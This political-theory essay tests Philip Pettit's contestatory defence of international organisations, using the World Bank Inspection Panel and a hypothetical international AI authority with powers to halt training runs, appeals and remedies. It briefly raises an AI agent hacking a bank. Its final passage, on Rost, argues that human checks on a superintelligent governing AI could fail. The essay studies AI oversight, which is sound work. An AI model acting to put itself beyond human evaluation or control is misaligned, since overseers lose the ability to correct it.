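When a national regulator ignores its critics, the critics can ask parliament to change the law. No parliament has authority over the World Bank or the United Nations, and voters do not elect the officials who run them. The political scientist Robert Dahl concluded in *Can international organizations be democratic?* (1999) that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". Pettit is more hopeful, and thinks people can have a good deal of democratic control over an international body by contesting its decisions, even if they never vote for anyone in it.

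### Pettit's three claims

Pettit begins by conceding that, on the collective-will view of democracy, giving power to international officials is a serious loss. He doesn't accept the reply that a government can always leave. Once a country has joined, the consequences of leaving on its own become so severe that it is no longer a feasible option, and the treaty can look like a slave contract. His defence therefore has to depend on the control people have while their country remains a member. He makes three claims about that control.

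1. Missing elections matter less internationally than they would at home. Governments have every reason to look for agreements that benefit them all, so they will not overlook good policies. Officials serve limited terms, so no clique can entrench itself. Contestation can keep officials to their task.
2. Contestation can work internationally, and sometimes better than at home. The governments that set up a body can define its purposes, insist on openness and create an impartial forum for complaints, which would meet Pettit's three preconditions. They are few and powerful, so they can demand these things more effectively than scattered citizens can demand them of a state.
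3. International bodies can strengthen contestation within states, because they give people somewhere to turn when their own government or a local majority mistreats them.

Pettit limits the second claim to bodies that no country or group of countries dominates. The claim also depends on governments to champion their citizens, which he expects mainly where parliaments, the press or courts can hold those governments to account at home.

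### What elections would have done

Pettit relies on elections to protect against false negatives, which are failures to identify policies that serve the common interest. Bargaining between governments protects against them less well. Most treaties bind only the states that agree to them, so a state that expects to lose can stay out, and any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto its resolutions. A party that loses an election has no such power. Governments also seek agreements that benefit themselves, and no government supports some proposals that would help many people.

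A group of states can keep control of an office even when limited terms prevent any one official from holding it for life. Every president of the World Bank has been an American citizen, and every managing director of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) has been a European.

Dahl doubted, more basically, that citizens of many countries could together control an international organisation as well as they control their governments at home. Citizens of democracies already find it hard to control their own country's foreign policy. To control an international organisation, they would need something like the public debate and party competition that national elections produce. Dahl preferred to call these organisations bureaucratic bargaining systems. He accepted that their benefits might justify some loss of democracy, but he wanted people to openly take that loss into account.

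Moravcsik (2004), in *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?*, replies that critics compare international bodies with an ideal that no state achieves. In practice, voters have little time for politics, and democracies often keep decisions away from them because some questions need expertise, majorities may threaten minorities, and small organised groups can defeat the interests of a large and inattentive public. If a democracy may have an independent central bank for such reasons, an international body that does a similar job should get the benefit of the doubt.

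Moravcsik applies this test to the European Union. Its officials have most freedom in central banking, constitutional law and technical regulation, which most advanced democracies also keep at a distance from politicians. When he wrote, the EU could spend only about 1.3 per cent of Europe's economic output and employed fewer people than a modest European city. Ordinary legislation needed between 70 and 100 per cent of the weighted votes of national governments. The clearest exception he found was the European Central Bank, which was more independent than any national bank he knew of.

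Moravcsik's comparison answers critics who object to every unelected official. It answers less well the complaint that treaties are hard to reverse. Every member state would have to agree to change the European Central Bank's mandate, for example. Moravcsik sees this unanimity rule as protection against an overbearing EU. He doubts that his favourable verdict on the EU applies to international bodies in general, because the EU's legitimacy depends on member states that are influential, democratic and competent.

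### Governments as champions of their citizens

Several important bodies fail Pettit's condition that no country or group dominates. The United States has about 16 per cent of the votes at the IMF, where the most important decisions need 85 per cent, so it can block them alone. Grant and Keohane (2005), in *Accountability and Abuses of Power in World Politics*, observe that the major financial powers control the boards of both the IMF and the World Bank. Senior World Bank officials who severely antagonised the American government, such as the Bank's chief economist Joseph Stiglitz, had to resign.

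Equal votes would not remove the problem, because some states can leave more easily than others. When the United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, the organisation lost one of its largest funders. A poor country that depends on World Bank loans could hardly leave the Bank. Pettit's concession about exit therefore describes weak states better than strong ones. A state that can leave easily can also threaten to do so, and the others may give way to keep it.

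Pettit's second condition is that governments act as champions of their citizens. International law lets a government decide whether to take up a citizen's complaint against a foreign state, so citizens can be left without a champion. This happened to the shareholders of Barcelona Traction, a Canadian company that supplied electricity in Spain and went bankrupt after decisions by Spanish courts. Canada pursued the matter for some years and then gave up. Belgium then sued Spain because most of the shareholders were apparently Belgian. In 1970 the International Court of Justice held that only the company's own country could bring the claim, and that a state is free to decide whether to protect its nationals and when to stop.

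A government may have good reasons to drop a complaint, such as a more important negotiation with the same country, but the person who complained then has no way to continue. Pettit expects domestic pressure to make governments try harder, which is plausible when many voters share the complaint but much less so when it comes from an unpopular individual. Yassin Kadi got off the UN sanctions list through a procedure he could start himself, without a government's sponsorship.

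In much of the world, governments face little domestic pressure of this kind. V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, estimated that 72 per cent of the world's people lived under autocracies in 2024. Some autocrats defend their citizens abroad, but the citizens cannot make them do it. Pettit's argument for contestation through governments therefore works for only a minority of the people a worldwide body would affect.

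Pettit suggests that others could also contest international decisions on people's behalf. Campaign groups already do this, and they can help people whose governments do not, if those people are free to contact them. Other writers have proposed a second UN assembly, elected by the people of the world, and Pettit thinks it could challenge the Security Council much as the European Parliament can reject proposals from the European Commission. But because this assembly would be elected, it does little to show that contestation can replace elections.

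### Accountability to whom

Grant and Keohane explain why people who agree that the World Bank should be accountable still disagree about what that would mean. By their definition, accountability means that some people have the right to hold others to a set of standards, judge whether they have met them, and punish them if they have not. This right belongs to those who gave the powerful their authority under the delegation model, and to those whom the powerful affect under the participation model.

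National elections satisfy both models, because voters authorise a government and also live under its decisions. At the World Bank, the people who authorise decisions are often not the people who live under them. Governments created the Bank and finance it, while farmers who lose their land to a dam live in a country that may have very few votes. The farmers may see a Bank official who answers faithfully to the American treasury as unaccountable, and the official may think the same of the farmers' representatives.

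Giving the right to everyone affected would not solve this. Oil prices affect everybody who buys petrol, so every driver would be entitled to take part in meetings of OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries. Within a state, the law settles who belongs to the public. Grant and Keohane argue that no such public exists for the world, because no law defines one and few people think of themselves as members of one. In surveys from the 1990s, only 15 per cent of respondents identified mainly with their continent or the world.

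They suggest using existing forms of accountability, such as supervision by states, control of budgets, courts, markets and damage to reputation. By these standards, they think international organisations are in many respects more accountable than powerful states. A finance ministry can withhold money from the World Bank, but nobody gave the United States its authority over foreigners and nobody can withdraw it. This is a good reason not to treat states as the democratic option. But most of these forms of accountability give control to governments, investors or managers, and a farmer threatened by a dam can make little use of any of them except courts and publicity.

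Buchanan and Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), propose a standard for deciding when such a body has the right to rule. They reject the consent of states as sufficient, since many governments do not represent their people and weak ones may have no real choice. They also reject full democracy as a requirement, because the conditions for it do not exist globally. Their alternative has several parts:

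- democratic states continue to consent to the institution,
- it does not persistently violate the most basic human rights,
- it provides benefits that people could not otherwise get, and no clearly better arrangement is available,
- it does not regularly betray its own stated procedures and goals,
- it gives outsiders enough information to judge all this, and lets them challenge its goals and the terms on which it is accountable.

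A benevolent dictator who kept his promises could meet the second, third and fourth requirements. A republican would therefore put most weight on consent and openness to challenge. This openness goes further than a right to appeal particular decisions, because it lets people question the institution's purpose. But Buchanan and Keohane rely on outside experts and campaign groups to use the information, and they do not require any forum that could overturn a decision. An institution could therefore meet their standard without giving people the editorial control that Pettit thinks democracy needs.

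The standard does suit a world in which most states are not democracies, because it does not treat an autocrat's signature as his subjects' consent. But it counts only the consent of democratic governments, so those subjects have no way to give their own. They would have to hope that foreign democracies and campaigners noticed their interests.

### Help against one's own government

Pettit's third claim is his most attractive, because it applies to people whose own governments do not defend them. His main example is Tasmania, which kept its laws against homosexual conduct after the rest of Australia had abandoned theirs. Nicholas Toonen, a Tasmanian campaigner, complained to the UN Human Rights Committee, which found in 1994 that the laws violated his right to privacy. The committee could not order Tasmania to repeal them, but Australia had signed the treaty that the committee oversees, and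 the federal parliament had the power to carry out treaties. Parliament passed a law protecting private sexual conduct between adults, and Tasmania repealed its own laws in 1997.

Critics said that Australia had surrendered some of its sovereignty. Pettit replies that the treaty protected a minority from a local majority, and so strengthened the contestatory side of Tasmanian democracy. He cites John Braithwaite and Peter Drahos's paradox that ordinary citizens sometimes gain sovereignty when elected parliaments lose some.

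The example is convincing, but it depended on democratic institutions in Australia. Toonen could campaign openly, and an elected federal parliament was willing to act on the committee's finding. Pettit also quotes Moravcsik's conclusion that international pressure on human rights succeeds when it can work through free public opinion and independent judges. Where a government has suppressed both, a similar finding by the committee may change nothing.

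A government can also deprive its citizens of a forum for challenging its decisions. The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints from individuals against their own states, and Russians used it heavily. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Council of Europe expelled it, and Russia ceased to be a party to the human rights convention that September. Russians cannot complain to the court about what their government has done since then.

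The committee and the court also differ from a body such as the World Bank because their power consists mostly of judging complaints about what states do. A regulator or a lender makes decisions of its own, so Toonen's victory does not show that people could have contested a decision by the UN itself.

### What other republicans propose

Republicans disagree about whom an international order should protect from domination. In *A Republican Law of Peoples* (2010), Pettit argues that states that already represent their citizens should prevent other states, companies and international agencies from dominating them, because outsiders who control a state also control the people in it. Linger's doctoral thesis, *Resisting the Global Leviathan* (2017), explains that Pettit wants common rules to restrain powerful actors and wants weaker states to form blocs to balance stronger ones. In *Just Freedom*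 (2014), Pettit relies more on agreements among many states, which would define the liberties each state should have.

Pettit (2010) proposes that well-governed states do whatever is possible and productive to help people under oppressive governments gain a representative state of their own. His caution is sensible, since invading may do more harm than good. But until the help succeeds, these people depend on the goodwill of foreigners, which Pettit's own theory does not count as protection.

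Linger finds a similar inconsistency in Pettit's account of relations between states. Within a country, Pettit wants an external check on anyone who could dominate others, yet he leaves states to enforce their own agreements. Linger also points out that a country could control the choices of people in many other countries without interfering with any of their governments, for example by closing its borders to all Muslims.

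Linger proposes an authority above states that could discipline states and companies, with democratic institutions at every level. Such an authority could itself dominate people, and no state would be strong enough to check it. Pettit could also defend his own arrangement by saying that states check one another from outside, and that several rivals may be safer than one enforcer. That defence holds when the rivals are roughly equal, but weak states have reason to doubt that they are.

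In *Democracy across Borders* (2007), the philosopher James Bohman argues that people now belong to several overlapping publics, not to a single nation. The same person might be a citizen of Kenya, a user of an international river and a worker in a global industry. Bohman's minimum requirement for democracy is that people can start a discussion about the terms on which others govern them. This power goes beyond objecting because it lets people put new subjects on the agenda, so it would help with false negatives, which Pettit's contestation handles badly. But Linger objects that overlapping publics would not ensure that each state can protect its own citizens from private power.

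In *What Is a Free State?* (2016), Cécile Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni defend states but argue that globalisation can leave them formally independent and unable to govern, for instance when companies can move their money to whichever country taxes them least. States may then need international institutions to recover some of the control they have lost. On this view, an international body deserves support if it makes citizens' control over their own state more effective, and suspicion if it replaces that control.

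This has the advantage of keeping elections somewhere in the system. It also gives a dictator no good reason to keep foreign critics out, because a free state is one whose citizens govern it. But it offers less to people living under a dictator. Bohman's approach is better for them in principle, since not every complaint has to go through a government, but in practice it needs forums that ordinary people can reach.

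### Global administrative law

Benedict Kingsbury, Nico Krisch and Richard Stewart studied such forums in *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law* (2005). They observed that international bodies now do much of what national agencies do, such as setting standards and approving projects. They use "global administrative law" to mean the rules and practices that make these bodies accountable by requiring them to operate openly, allow participation and review, give reasons for their decisions and act lawfully. No legislature enacted this law as a whole. Different institutions adopted parts of it, often after protests or pressure from national courts.

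The rules can also help people affected by another country's regulators. American law restricted imports of shrimp from countries whose fishing methods endangered sea turtles. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeal judges accepted the law's aim but criticised the procedure, because American officials had given the exporting countries no formal hearing, no written reasons for refusing them and no way to appeal. The officials were accountable to American voters, who had little reason to care how Asian fishing industries were treated.

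Kingsbury and his colleagues treat these rules as a way to improve accountability without waiting for a global democracy. They acknowledge that the rules may favour rich countries and companies, which are better able to use them. Whether people without money or an influential government can use the rules depends on the forum. The World Bank has run one forum for more than thirty years.

### The World Bank Inspection Panel

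The World Bank lends governments money for projects such as roads and dams. In the 1980s it supported the Sardar Sarovar dam on India's Narmada river, which would flood the homes of many thousands of people. After years of protest, an independent review found in 1992 that the Bank had broken its own policies on resettlement and the environment. The Bank's board responded by creating a three-member Inspection Panel, which began work in 1994. Bradlow (2026) calls the panel the first independent accountability mechanism at any international organisation in *The World Bank Wants to Change the Way It Manages Complaints*.

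Any two people in the borrowing country can complain to the Panel together if they think that the Bank's failure to follow its own policies has harmed them or is likely to. They need neither a lawyer nor their government's permission. A local organisation can represent them, and a foreign one can do so in exceptional cases. The Bank's managers reply to the complaint, and the Panel then recommends whether to investigate. If the board approves an investigation, the Panel visits the area and reports on whether the Bank broke its policies. Panel members serve for five years and can never work for the Bank afterwards, so they have no career there to protect.

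By May 2026 the Panel had received 186 complaints, 52 of them from Africa, about projects in 56 countries, according to Bradlow. That is fewer than six complaints a year, although the Bank approves hundreds of projects a year. Few complaints lead to a full investigation. Devex's *Inspection Panel marks 25 years of accountability at the World Bank* reported that the Panel was conducting its 36th investigation after 128 complaints. Some of the others ended early for good reasons. For example, the Panel may decide not to investigate because of what managers propose to do about the problem, according to Devex's *What you need to know about the World Bank's Inspection Panel*. The low numbers could mean that most projects harm nobody, or that most people affected have never heard of the Panel.

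Some complaints had large effects. The first concerned Arun III, a dam in Nepal, and the Bank withdrew from the project in 1995 after the Panel's investigation. In Uganda, villagers complained that workers on a road project had sexually abused local girls. The Bank cancelled its funding in 2015 and later introduced stricter measures against sexual violence on the projects it finances. In Tanzania, the Panel investigated REGROW, a tourism and conservation project, and says the case revealed the risks to people living near protected areas when conservation projects restrict their access to natural resources.

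A case from China shows what the Panel can do for people whose government dominates them. In 1999 the Bank planned to lend money to move about 58,000 poor farmers into a traditionally Tibetan and Mongolian area of Qinghai province. The International Campaign for Tibet, based in Washington, complained on behalf of people in the area, who would have taken a serious risk by complaining openly. The Panel found that the Bank had broken several of its own policies, partly because fear had prevented proper consultation. When the board demanded further studies, China withdrew its loan request and said it would pay for the project itself.

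The complaint therefore stopped the Bank from taking part in the resettlement, but it gave the local people no control over their government. A lender can lose its influence at this point, since a rich enough borrower can do without the loan. The Panel can keep complainants' names secret, and in 2016 it issued guidelines on retaliation, which Devex says were the first from any mechanism of its kind. But it has no power to stop a government from punishing people who complain.

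The Inspection Panel also cannot stop a project, order compensation or find a government at fault. Its reports go to the World Bank's board, where the governments that approved the loan make the decision. The Bank's managers write a plan to correct the problems, and the board approves it. The World Bank's *Overview of Status of Implementation of Ongoing Management Action Plans* (2025) shows that managers also report on their own progress twice a year. Until the 2025 financial year, the Panel had never recommended that someone verify a plan. Since January 2025, a separate Dispute Resolution Service has offered complainants a voluntary way to settle disputes, as the Inspection Panel's *2025 IPN Operating Procedures* (2025) explains. This may get them help sooner, but a borrower who dislikes the terms can refuse them.

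Courts have not filled the gap. The International Finance Corporation, a part of the World Bank Group that lends to companies, has its own complaints office. In 2013 that office found serious failures in the corporation's handling of a loan for a coal power plant in Gujarat, India. Local fishermen and farmers thought the corporation's response was inadequate and sued it in the United States. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the corporation's claim that it was almost completely immune from lawsuits, but lower courts then dismissed the case, mainly because the harmful conduct had taken place in India.

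The Panel gives affected people the forum Pettit demands, and it is more independent than an office that answers to the managers it investigates. But he also requires that someone impartial be able to overturn a bad decision, and the Panel does not meet this requirement. Complainants depend on the board to act, so they are closer to petitioners than to editors, although a published finding makes them hard to ignore. The board could make their position much stronger by letting the Panel suspend payments while it investigates, and by setting aside money in each loan to compensate people if the Bank breaks its rules.

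Even these powers would not make the Panel a substitute for elections. It can decide that the Bank broke its resettlement policy, but not that the policy was too weak or that the Bank should have funded clinics instead of a dam. Someone who wants to change those choices has to persuade governments with votes on the board. Farmers in a democracy can at least try to do this at the next election, but those under a dictatorship have to rely on campaigners and on governments that answer to other people.

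## Testing the defence on an international AI authority

The World Bank's Inspection Panel examines projects that take years to build, but an international AI authority might have to stop a company within hours, and the people affected would need a forum that could respond as quickly. As of early December 2026, no such authority exists. The UN has created two bodies that cannot give orders, and more than 30 governments have asked its members to consider something stronger.

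### What exists and what is on offer

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 researchers who assess evidence about what AI can do and the harm it may cause. Finlay (2026) explains in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that all 193 UN member states established it by resolution. She adds that the panel should supply evidence to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments meet companies, researchers and campaigners. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) report in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that the panel's preliminary findings included harm to children and damage to democratic institutions. The next Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027, according to UN India's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*.

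Anyone can contest a scientific report by publishing a better one, so the panel doesn't need a court of appeal. It would need one if an authority used the panel's findings to decide which AI models to stop.

Twenty-two political leaders signed a joint declaration on the most advanced AI models on 21 September. They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). By November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norway's prime minister, who launched the declaration with Finland's president, compared the institution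 to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

Convening states means calling a meeting, which falls well short of stopping a training run. The declaration is not binding and sets no thresholds (Hindustan Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026). The signatories also don't say who would decide that a model had crossed a threshold, or where anyone could object. Neither the United States nor China signed at the launch. The following day, President Trump rejected any international scheme for governing AI, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026).

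At a summit that the UN and Barbados hosted in Bridgetown on 23 November, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of advanced models, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*.

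This plan is more modest than the word "oversight" suggests. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. He told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that he wanted to make national approaches more compatible "without imposing a single model". Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had agreed to take part.

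Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at the summit that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules* reports that, when an interviewer asked, she said an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados and her government should be able to cut off a model in an emergency. It also reports that she wanted the off switch to be a condition of sale.

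The switch would give Barbados what Pettit calls interventional control, because its government could use it without first persuading foreign officials. But it would work only on models that people in Barbados had bought. It could not stop an agent in another country from attacking the bank, and liability would be worth little unless a court could make the company pay. Poorer states might not be able to respond to an attack at all. According to a World Bank report cited by Gill, high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

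Small states can gain influence by acting together. In Jamaica Information Service's *Caribbean Countries Encouraged to Pursue Coordinated Approach to Governance of AI* (2026), a Jamaican minister argues that one position from the Caribbean Community would count for more than 15 separate ones.

### Models for an authority

Regroup Playbook compares the two agencies that people most often suggest copying. OpenAI's leaders have proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that could inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment. Regroup Playbook prefers the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets technical standards for air travel and leaves national regulators to enforce them. It argues that nuclear-style verification is nearly impossible for AI because software is easy to copy. The argument is good for existing models, but training a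 new frontier model takes large data centres full of specialised chips, which inspectors could find more easily than copies of software.

In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute is an American group that thinks superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs and track AI chips. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist.

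| Model | Who decides | Who may object |
|---|---|---|
| Institution in the September declaration | Not settled | Not settled |
| Framework that Guterres proposed | Mainly national authorities, following common principles | Not settled, though national courts could hear some complaints |
| Inspectorate like the IAEA | Inspectors report, and a board of 35 states decides whether there was a breach | The accused state can address the board but cannot take its finding to arbitration |
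| Standards body like ICAO | A council of states adopts standards by a two-thirds vote | A majority of member states can reject a standard, and a single state can give notice that it will not follow one |
| Draft treaty of 2025 | A coalition of states led by the United States and China | Chiefly the member governments |

The bar on arbitration comes from the IAEA's standard agreement with states that have renounced nuclear weapons. Arbitrators can hear other disputes under the agreement, but not a dispute over the board's finding that it cannot verify a state's compliance, which is the finding the state would most want to contest. ICAO leaves states more room to object, partly because it gives fewer orders. In both organisations, a company or citizen normally has to persuade a government to act for them.

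### The halt order from notice to remedy

None of these proposals explains how someone could appeal against a halt order. To test Pettit's defence fairly, suppose that 20 states, including the United States and China, create a board with the power to stop a training run and adopt the procedural protections that have helped challengers elsewhere.

1. On day 1 the board orders the developer to pause, tells it which published standard the model has breached, gives brief reasons and announces the order.
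2. By day 7 it publishes a summary of its grounds. The developer receives the full test results for its own model, and a special advocate sees any intelligence reports.
3. By day 30 a tribunal that the board does not appoint upholds the order, annuls it or sends it back for better reasons.
4. On day 60 the order expires unless the board renews it with new reasons.

The standard in this example requires training to stop once a model can break into well-defended computer networks without human help. The board says that an unfinished copy of this model did so in a test.

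| Party | What it could see | Where it could go | What it could win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The standard, its own test results and a summary of any intelligence | The tribunal | Annulment, better reasons and perhaps compensation |
| State outside the group | What the board publishes | Other governments, or the tribunal if the treaty admits non-members | Consultation, or reconsideration of the order |
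| User | What the board publishes | The tribunal, probably only in support of the developer | A narrower order |
| Citizen who thinks the board too lenient | What the board publishes, if it must explain why it lifts an order | Nowhere, unless the treaty creates a right to demand review | A reasoned answer and perhaps reconsideration |

The developer is in a strong position because it knows its model better than the board does. It might show, for example, that the test network had a flaw that real networks lack. But it could still end up like the managers in *Chenery*, who won their case and then lost again when the agency found better grounds.

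Suppose Barbados is the state outside the group. It has reason to want the order lifted, because the finished model might help its hospitals, and reason to want it kept, because the model might attack its banks. Treaties do not normally create rights for states that haven't joined them, so the tribunal could refuse to hear Barbados's complaint. Barbados's market is also too small for the developer to fear losing it. The treaty could open the tribunal to any state whose people the decision affects. This would create little extra work for the members, since the board would have to prepare a defence anyway.

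The user might be a software firm in Kenya that has promised its customers features based on the new model. The order costs the firm money, but courts are often reluctant to compensate people for the loss of a product that never existed. The developer will make most of the firm's arguments as long as their interests align. But if the developer settled with the board by agreeing to sell the finished model only to large American companies, the firm would need its own legal standing. Anthropic's customers were in a worse position during the June 2026 directive because they did not know what standard officials were applying.

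Suppose the board lets the run resume on day 40 because the developer has promised to keep the model off the internet. A teacher in Jakarta thinks the promise is worthless. She has no contract with the developer and has suffered no loss, and her risk is the same as everyone else's. A tribunal that used the American rules on standing would almost certainly refuse to hear her challenge.

A rule like the one in the European Union's Aarhus Regulation could help someone like the teacher. As amended in 2021, the regulation lets 4,000 people ask an EU institution to review an act or omission that they think breaches environmental law, provided they come from at least five member states, with at least 250 from each. The institution must reply with reasons, and the challengers can take the reply to court. An AI treaty could require signatures from several continents instead. The teacher would still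 need thousands of people to join her, but she would not need her government's permission.

Like the World Bank's Inspection Panel, the tribunal could not help the teacher if she thought the standard itself allowed too much danger. She would have to persuade governments to change it, perhaps with support from an assembly like the one the Citizens' Track proposes.

### Whether the authority could meet Pettit's conditions

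Pettit's three preconditions for contestation are shared considerations, transparency and trusted adjudication. For international bodies, he also requires that no country or group of countries dominate.

The signatories of the September declaration agree that people must keep control of AI, and that the gap between countries in access to its benefits should not widen. But governments could accept both considerations and still disagree about a particular run, because one needs better hospitals and another fears a cyberattack. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* reports that the industry is also divided, with executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX urging a slowdown while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead. Pettit would allow governments to refer such disagreements to a fair procedure, but they would first have to agree on one,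 and Trump has rejected any international scheme.

Transparency is easier to achieve. The board could publish its standards and summaries, and proxies could examine the hazard information. The board would need legal power to inspect companies, because voluntary promises leave gaps. In the Paris Call, a declaration France launched in September, governments and AI companies promised to disclose the capabilities and risks of frontier models. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta had not signed, and that nobody had explained how to enforce the commitments.

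Hostile states have managed to create trusted adjudication before, so it may be possible between rivals such as the United States and China. After the hostage crisis of 1979 to 1981, Iran and the United States created a tribunal in The Hague. Each government appointed three of its nine members, and those six chose the other three or left the choice to an outsider. Companies and individuals with claims of at least $250,000 could bring them directly, and the tribunal has resolved more than 3,900 cases. Iranian money held on deposit to pay successful American claimants helped the tribunal work. An AI tribunal would rule on current security matters, and no deposit could guarantee that a government would obey its rulings.

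The condition that no country dominates is the hardest to meet. The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 per cent and the EU 5 per cent. Without the United States and China, the authority could reach few frontier developers. If they join, either can threaten to leave, and both will probably demand a veto.

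Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, a two-thirds vote can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, provided it includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of the rest. The result binds even the countries that voted against it. The rule is designed for unequal groups, so that neither can outvote the other and no single country has a veto. It would not work if the United States and China formed one of the groups, because a majority of two is two, and each would have a veto. A group of the ten countries with the most computing capacity would avoid this, but the United States might refuse to join a body in which countries with far less capacity could outvote it.

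Other countries have some power. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Netherlands signed the September declaration. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr that countries such as India, Japan and Brazil should together open their markets only to companies that accept mandatory testing and independent audits. President Macron of France argued in a message to the Barbados summit that companies should have to accept the Paris Call's principles in return for market access, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. Such conditions could make domination by two countries less complete, but they would mostly help countries with large markets, so Barbados would still depend on its allies.

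An authority created soon would therefore probably fail Pettit's condition, so his argument for international contestation would not fully apply to it. People would not necessarily be freer without it, because the United States and China already have most of the computing capacity, and no international tribunal can currently make either of them explain its decisions about that capacity. The danger of a weak authority is that the two governments could use its approval to make their own decisions look impartial.

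### When the authority does nothing

People can challenge a halt order more easily than a failure to issue one, and they may not notice the failure until the harm occurs. By then it may be too late for a remedy, because once people have downloaded and copied a model, no court can get all the copies back.

Failing to act may therefore be the more serious error, though this depends on how dangerous the models are. Halting a useful model can also lead to deaths, for instance by delaying the discovery of a drug. Those deaths are easy to miss too, but the developer has a strong reason to point them out.

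Courts can sometimes review a failure to act. In 1999 several organisations asked the US Environmental Protection Agency to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars, and in 2003 it refused. The Supreme Court held in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), by five to four, that the agency had to justify its refusal on grounds that the statute allowed. The Court heard the case partly because Massachusetts was losing coastline to the rising sea and, as a state, had a stronger claim to be heard. Barbados might make a similar argument to an AI tribunal. But the agency did not issue its first standards until 2010, 11 years after the request, and an AI authority would have to respond in days or weeks.

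Licensing is a better solution for the largest runs. Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that thinks present controls are far too weak. He wants companies to prove that their systems are safe and controllable before they develop or release them. If a run above a certain size needed a licence, it could not proceed until the board approved it, and the board would have to give reasons that others could challenge.

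Licensing would also give the board more power, since every developer above the threshold would depend on its permission. A high threshold would limit that dependence to a few companies, but the board would then miss dangerous models that took less computing power to train. People would still need a right to demand review of those models, and a public advocate with access to the secret evidence could use that right on their behalf.

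In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil rights group, objects that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, while the EU and the United States could already hold AI companies liable under existing laws. He is right that enforcement need not wait for a treaty, and many people would find a national court easier to reach than an international tribunal. But one country's courts can do little about a training run in another country whose government wants it to continue.

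Without an authority, the company or its government decides whether to continue, and the teacher in Jakarta cannot even demand a reply. A right to contest the board's inaction would give her more control, even if it were slow and incomplete.

### What happens during an appeal

Suspending a halt order during an appeal lets the dangerous training continue, but keeping the order in force may let a rival overtake the developer before the developer wins its appeal.

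The Chicago Convention, ICAO's founding treaty, contains both rules. When ICAO's council decides whether an international airline is complying with the convention, its decision normally stays in force during an appeal. An appeal suspends its other decisions. This difference makes sense if letting an unsafe airline fly is worse than grounding a safe one for a few months.

The EU's courts decide case by case whether to suspend a measure while it is being challenged. In December 1998 the EU banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic farmers used to make animals grow faster, because it feared that resistant bacteria would spread to people. Pfizer, which made the drug, asked the court to suspend the ban during its challenge. The court's president refused in June 1999 because public health mattered more than the company's losses. The court upheld the ban in September 2002, so even a win for Pfizer would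 have come more than three years after the ban took effect.

A tribunal could make the comparison more explicit. Let *p* be the probability that the board is right about the danger, *H* the expected harm from each further day of training if it is right, and *C* the daily cost of the pause if it is wrong. The order should stay in force as long as

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Suppose a pause costs the developer $3 million a day and the tribunal thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the board is right. The order should still stand if each day of training would do more than $27 million of expected harm if the board is right. A board that fears a catastrophe will nearly always claim more than that. If the tribunal accepted the board's figure for *H*, it would almost never suspend an order, so it has to test that figure early, at least roughly.

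The best reply to this difficulty is that a pause is usually reversible. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so a company that wins its appeal can continue from the last copy. The company cannot recover the lost time, but the board could reduce the damage by pausing rivals' runs that breach the same standard. A fund could also compensate companies for wrongful orders. A levy on all developers should finance it, because a board that had to pay compensation from its own budget might hesitate to stop a dangerous run. The saved copy would also need protection, since a thief could continue the training.

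Under these measures, the developer would still suffer real losses, but it would get a ruling within a month. A government that acts alone to stop a model, or a company that ignores a warning about one, does not have to offer anyone a hearing that quickly.

### Judges who cannot check the evidence

Faster hearings would not solve the problem Rost (2026) identifies in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*. He argues that theories of legitimate government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. Legislators can hold a central bank to account because they and their advisers can follow its reasons, judge its results and replace its leaders. If one of these checks is weak, the others can still work. Rost then imagines a superintelligent AI system governing with constitutionally limited powers, and concludes that the checks would fail together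 because they all depend on people's ability to evaluate what the system does.

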